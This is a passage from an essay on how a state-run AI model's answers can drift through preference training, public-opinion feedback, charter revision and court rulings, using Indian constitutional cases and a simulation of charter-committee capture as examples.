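A model can drift even when the law and public opinion stay the same. Suppose the public is evenly split on an answer and a ministry recruits 1,000 new scorers for each version of its model. By chance, 48.5 per cent of one panel might favour the answer and 51.5 per cent of the next. Two random panels of this size will differ by three points or more nearly one time in five. Preference training with a regularisation weight of 0.1 would then raise the answer's frequency from about 35 per cent in one version to about 65 per cent in the next.

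A model with that weight exaggerates real changes in opinion in the same way. If support for an answer rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the model goes from giving that answer 12 per cent of the time to 88 per cent. The public might take six or seven years to move that far, but users would see the whole change on the day the ministry released a new version.

Under charter training, replacing the judging model carries a similar risk, so the ministry should compare the old and new judges' scores before switching.

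The public may also learn some of its views from the model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side leaned towards that side, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for years or extends to beliefs as deep as those about marriage.

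If it does, preference training can create the majority it then follows. Let *s* be the share of people who favour an answer and *m* the share of the time the model gives it. Suppose that between one version and the next, 5 per cent of people adopt whatever the model told them. The new share is then

s′ = 0.95s + 0.05m

With a weight of 0.1 and 55 per cent support at the start, the results are:

| Number of retrainings | Public in favour | How often the model gives the answer |
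|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 88% |
| 1 | 57% | 94% |
| 3 | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | 64% | over 99% |
| 10 | 72% | over 99% |

A pollster who arrived after the tenth version would find a large and apparently genuine majority. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and families, films and politicians would also influence people. The growth comes from the exaggeration, because at a weight of 1, *m* equals *s* and the feedback changes nothing.

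A model that followed constitutional morality would also influence people. A government could train a model to defend its own reading of equality, wait ten years, and cite polls as proof that the public agrees. To detect this, the ministry could give a random group of users a version that explains the law and the main views but offers no verdict, and compare their opinions with everyone else's. The ministry would have to tell users about the test.

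### A charter that records disagreement

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to revise a model charter without hiding who disagreed. They work at the University of Southern Denmark and use a Danish state-built model as their example. Each provision in their charter has one of three labels:

- **Settled** provisions are those that people have agreed on after deliberation. Commitments based on human rights, and hard limits on what the system may do, count as settled from the start.
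- **Contested** provisions are those on which people still disagree in good faith, in a way that follows their social position. The charter prints a main version and at least one minority version, and records who proposed each and why.
- **Underdetermined** provisions deliberately leave a matter open until the model is in use, for example where the laws of two countries conflict.

Anyone who wants a provision labelled contested has to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a group, not just individuals, and concerns values, not facts. The same people write the main and minority versions of a contested provision, so that the minority version isn't worse. A committee reviews these provisions regularly and can make a minority version the main one. Developers then decide whether the model describes both versions, uses the main one by default, or refers the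 user to a person.

For the temple question, a charter could print both Justice Chandrachud's view and Justice Malhotra's, so a later committee could change their order without reconstructing the argument.

The couple question is harder. Opinion on gay relationships varies with religion and region, so a critic could ask for the question to be labeled contested. A gay man could reply that his equal standing is a human right and so was settled from the start. Whoever decides what counts as a human right would settle the dispute, but the three labels don't help make that decision.

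Beltoft and colleagues trace how Anthropic rewrote the charter for its Claude models. The first research version had fewer than 350 words. The 2023 version drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that DeepMind had written for a chatbot called Sparrow. The current version explains its reasons at length and ranks four broad goals, with safety first. Beltoft and colleagues find this direction troubling because others can no longer easily reuse one part of the charter or trace a rule to an outside authority. That seems a little harsh, since a reader can argue with a stated reason more easily than with a rule taken from Apple's terms of service. But Anthropic could make all these changes without a vote by its models' users. A ministry's charter would be equally easy to change unless Parliament gave it an amendment procedure like the one in Article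 368.

### What the simulation shows

Letting citizens propose changes could let hostile groups take over the charter. Beltoft and colleagues tested this with a computer simulation of 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. Developers held half the seats, and a lottery filled the rest with citizens. Each proposed provision was secretly either harmful or harmless. The simulation ran for 100 rounds:

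1. In each round, 20 citizens proposed a provision. Honest citizens proposed a harmful one 5 per cent of the time, by mistake. Citizens trying to capture the charter did so 90 per cent of the time.
2. Another 5 per cent of citizens reviewed existing provisions and could claim that one was contested.
3. The committee dealt with up to 20 proposals and claims, and adopted a proposal if at least half its members voted for it. Honest members judged harm correctly 85 per cent of the time. Members acting in bad faith voted for harmful proposals 95 per cent of the time.

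A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless. The researchers ran each setting 30 times to find the largest share of bad-faith citizens at which at least 95 per cent of runs still passed. This limit was 55 per cent when those citizens pushed harmful provisions, 80 per cent when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65 per cent when half used each tactic.

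Flooding did harm by delaying good provisions. These runs ended with an average of 2,737 items in the queue, and even runs with no bad-faith citizens ended with 465. A party might therefore be able to keep a new protection for Dalits out of a charter just by keeping the committee busy.

With 60 per cent of citizens trying to capture the charter, 98 per cent of provisions were harmless in the median run, but more than a quarter of runs failed. The lottery took place only once per run, so an unlucky draw affected all 100 rounds.

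The researchers then varied the developers' share of the seats. These are the results when at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith and used a mix of the two tactics:

| Seats held by developers | Median share of provisions that were harmless |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If *B* of the 50 members act in bad faith, a harmful proposal can expect

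0.95B + 0.15(50 − B) = 7.5 + 0.8B

votes. It needs 25, so it will usually pass once *B* reaches 22. When developers hold three-quarters of the seats, citizens have at most 13, and even if all 13 act in bad faith they can't pass it. When developers hold a quarter, citizens have at least 37 seats. If three-quarters of those citizens act in bad faith, there are about 28 bad-faith members, and harmful proposals pass easily.

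The protection therefore depends on every developer being honest, an assumption Beltoft and colleagues state openly. If the developers acted in bad faith and held three-quarters of the seats, they could pass whatever they liked, however honest the citizens were. The simulation shows how many trustworthy members a committee needs, but not how to find them. India gave the protective role to its judges through the basic structure doctrine, and in 1976 most of the judges who heard the detention case failed in it. If a ministry chose the developers itself, they would probably be less independent than a court.

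The simulation also assumes that each provision has a correct label for the committee to find. On the temple question, each side might call the other's proposal harmful, and no correct label exists to show who is right.

### Comparing the kinds of drift

| Change | Visibility | Speed | How to reverse it | Who can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | A public bill and recorded votes | Usually months | Another amendment, or a ruling on the basic structure | Two-thirds of those voting in Parliament, sometimes with half the states |
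| Reinterpretation | A published judgment, but no change of text | One day, after years of litigation | A later bench, or an amendment | A majority of the judges on a bench |
| Shift in opinion | Visible only if someone repeats the same survey | One or two points a year in the American series | Nobody can order it | The public and whoever influences it |
| Retraining or a new system prompt | None, unless the operator publishes it | An afternoon to a few months | Easy, if the developers kept the old version | The ministry or its contractor |

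Constitutional amendments are slow and hard to miss, but judges can reverse a right in a day. Public opinion on a moral question rarely moves far in a year, but once it has changed, it is harder to restore than a right because nobody can appeal against it.

Retraining is the easiest change to hide, and it can affect a model whichever target it follows. The ministry would therefore need to keep old versions of the model and publish how each new one answers a fixed set of questions.

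### A revision rule for a public model

Suppose that in 2027 the Supreme Court hears the petitions to review its 2018 Sabarimala judgment and restores the bar on women aged 10 to 50. A state-built model has been telling women that they may enter. Its ministry could follow this rule:

1. **Find the affected answers.** Every legal statement in the charter names the article or judgment it depends on. On the day of the ruling, the ministry searches for the overruled judgment and adds a dated notice to the system prompt.
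2. **Restate the law.** Two lawyers, working separately, write down what the Court decided. Developers adopt the points on which they agree, and the model describes the others as unsettled.
3. **Leave the other provisions alone.** A ruling about temple entry does not change how the model speaks about women or what it refuses to help with. Changing those provisions requires the charter's full amendment procedure.
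4. **Keep the old reasoning.** The 2018 majority's view becomes a minority version, with its dates.
5. **Test in both directions.** Testers ask questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should not, in all 22 languages.
6. **Publish and review.** The ministry publishes the old and new answers and the names of the officials who approved them. A parliamentary committee examines them before the developers retrain the model.

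The day after the ruling, a woman of 30 asks whether she can go to the temple. The model tells her that the temple may now turn her away, gives the date of the judgment and explains that the Court had held the opposite since 2018. It does not say she was wrong to want to go. If she asks whether the judges were right, it gives both views. A Muslim woman who asks about her inheritance gets the same answer as the day before, unless the judgment also covered inheritance.

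The fifth step matters because the model will have trained on years of articles saying that women may enter. It could return to that answer if a user quotes one of those articles or if someone removes the notice too early. Testers should therefore include questions that cite the overruled judgment as current law.

The rule for updating the model has to be the same whether or not the ministry likes a ruling. If officials could take a year to update it after losing a case but only a day after winning one, the model would in practice follow the government.

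A ministry that followed majority preference could use a similar rule for polls. It would change an answer only after two surveys, taken a year apart with the same wording, both showed a new majority by more than the margin of error. This would keep a month of angry news from changing the model's advice, but it would also delay changes that people really wanted.

The hardest case would be a ruling that took away a protection, for example by letting parents annul an adult daughter's marriage. The model would have to tell the worried parent that the law now allowed the annulment, because a false statement of the law could hurt the daughter too. But as with estrangement after *Lata Singh*, the model would not have to recommend something just because the law allows it. Under the third step, it could still explain what an annulment would do to the daughter and suggest that the parent talk to her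 first.
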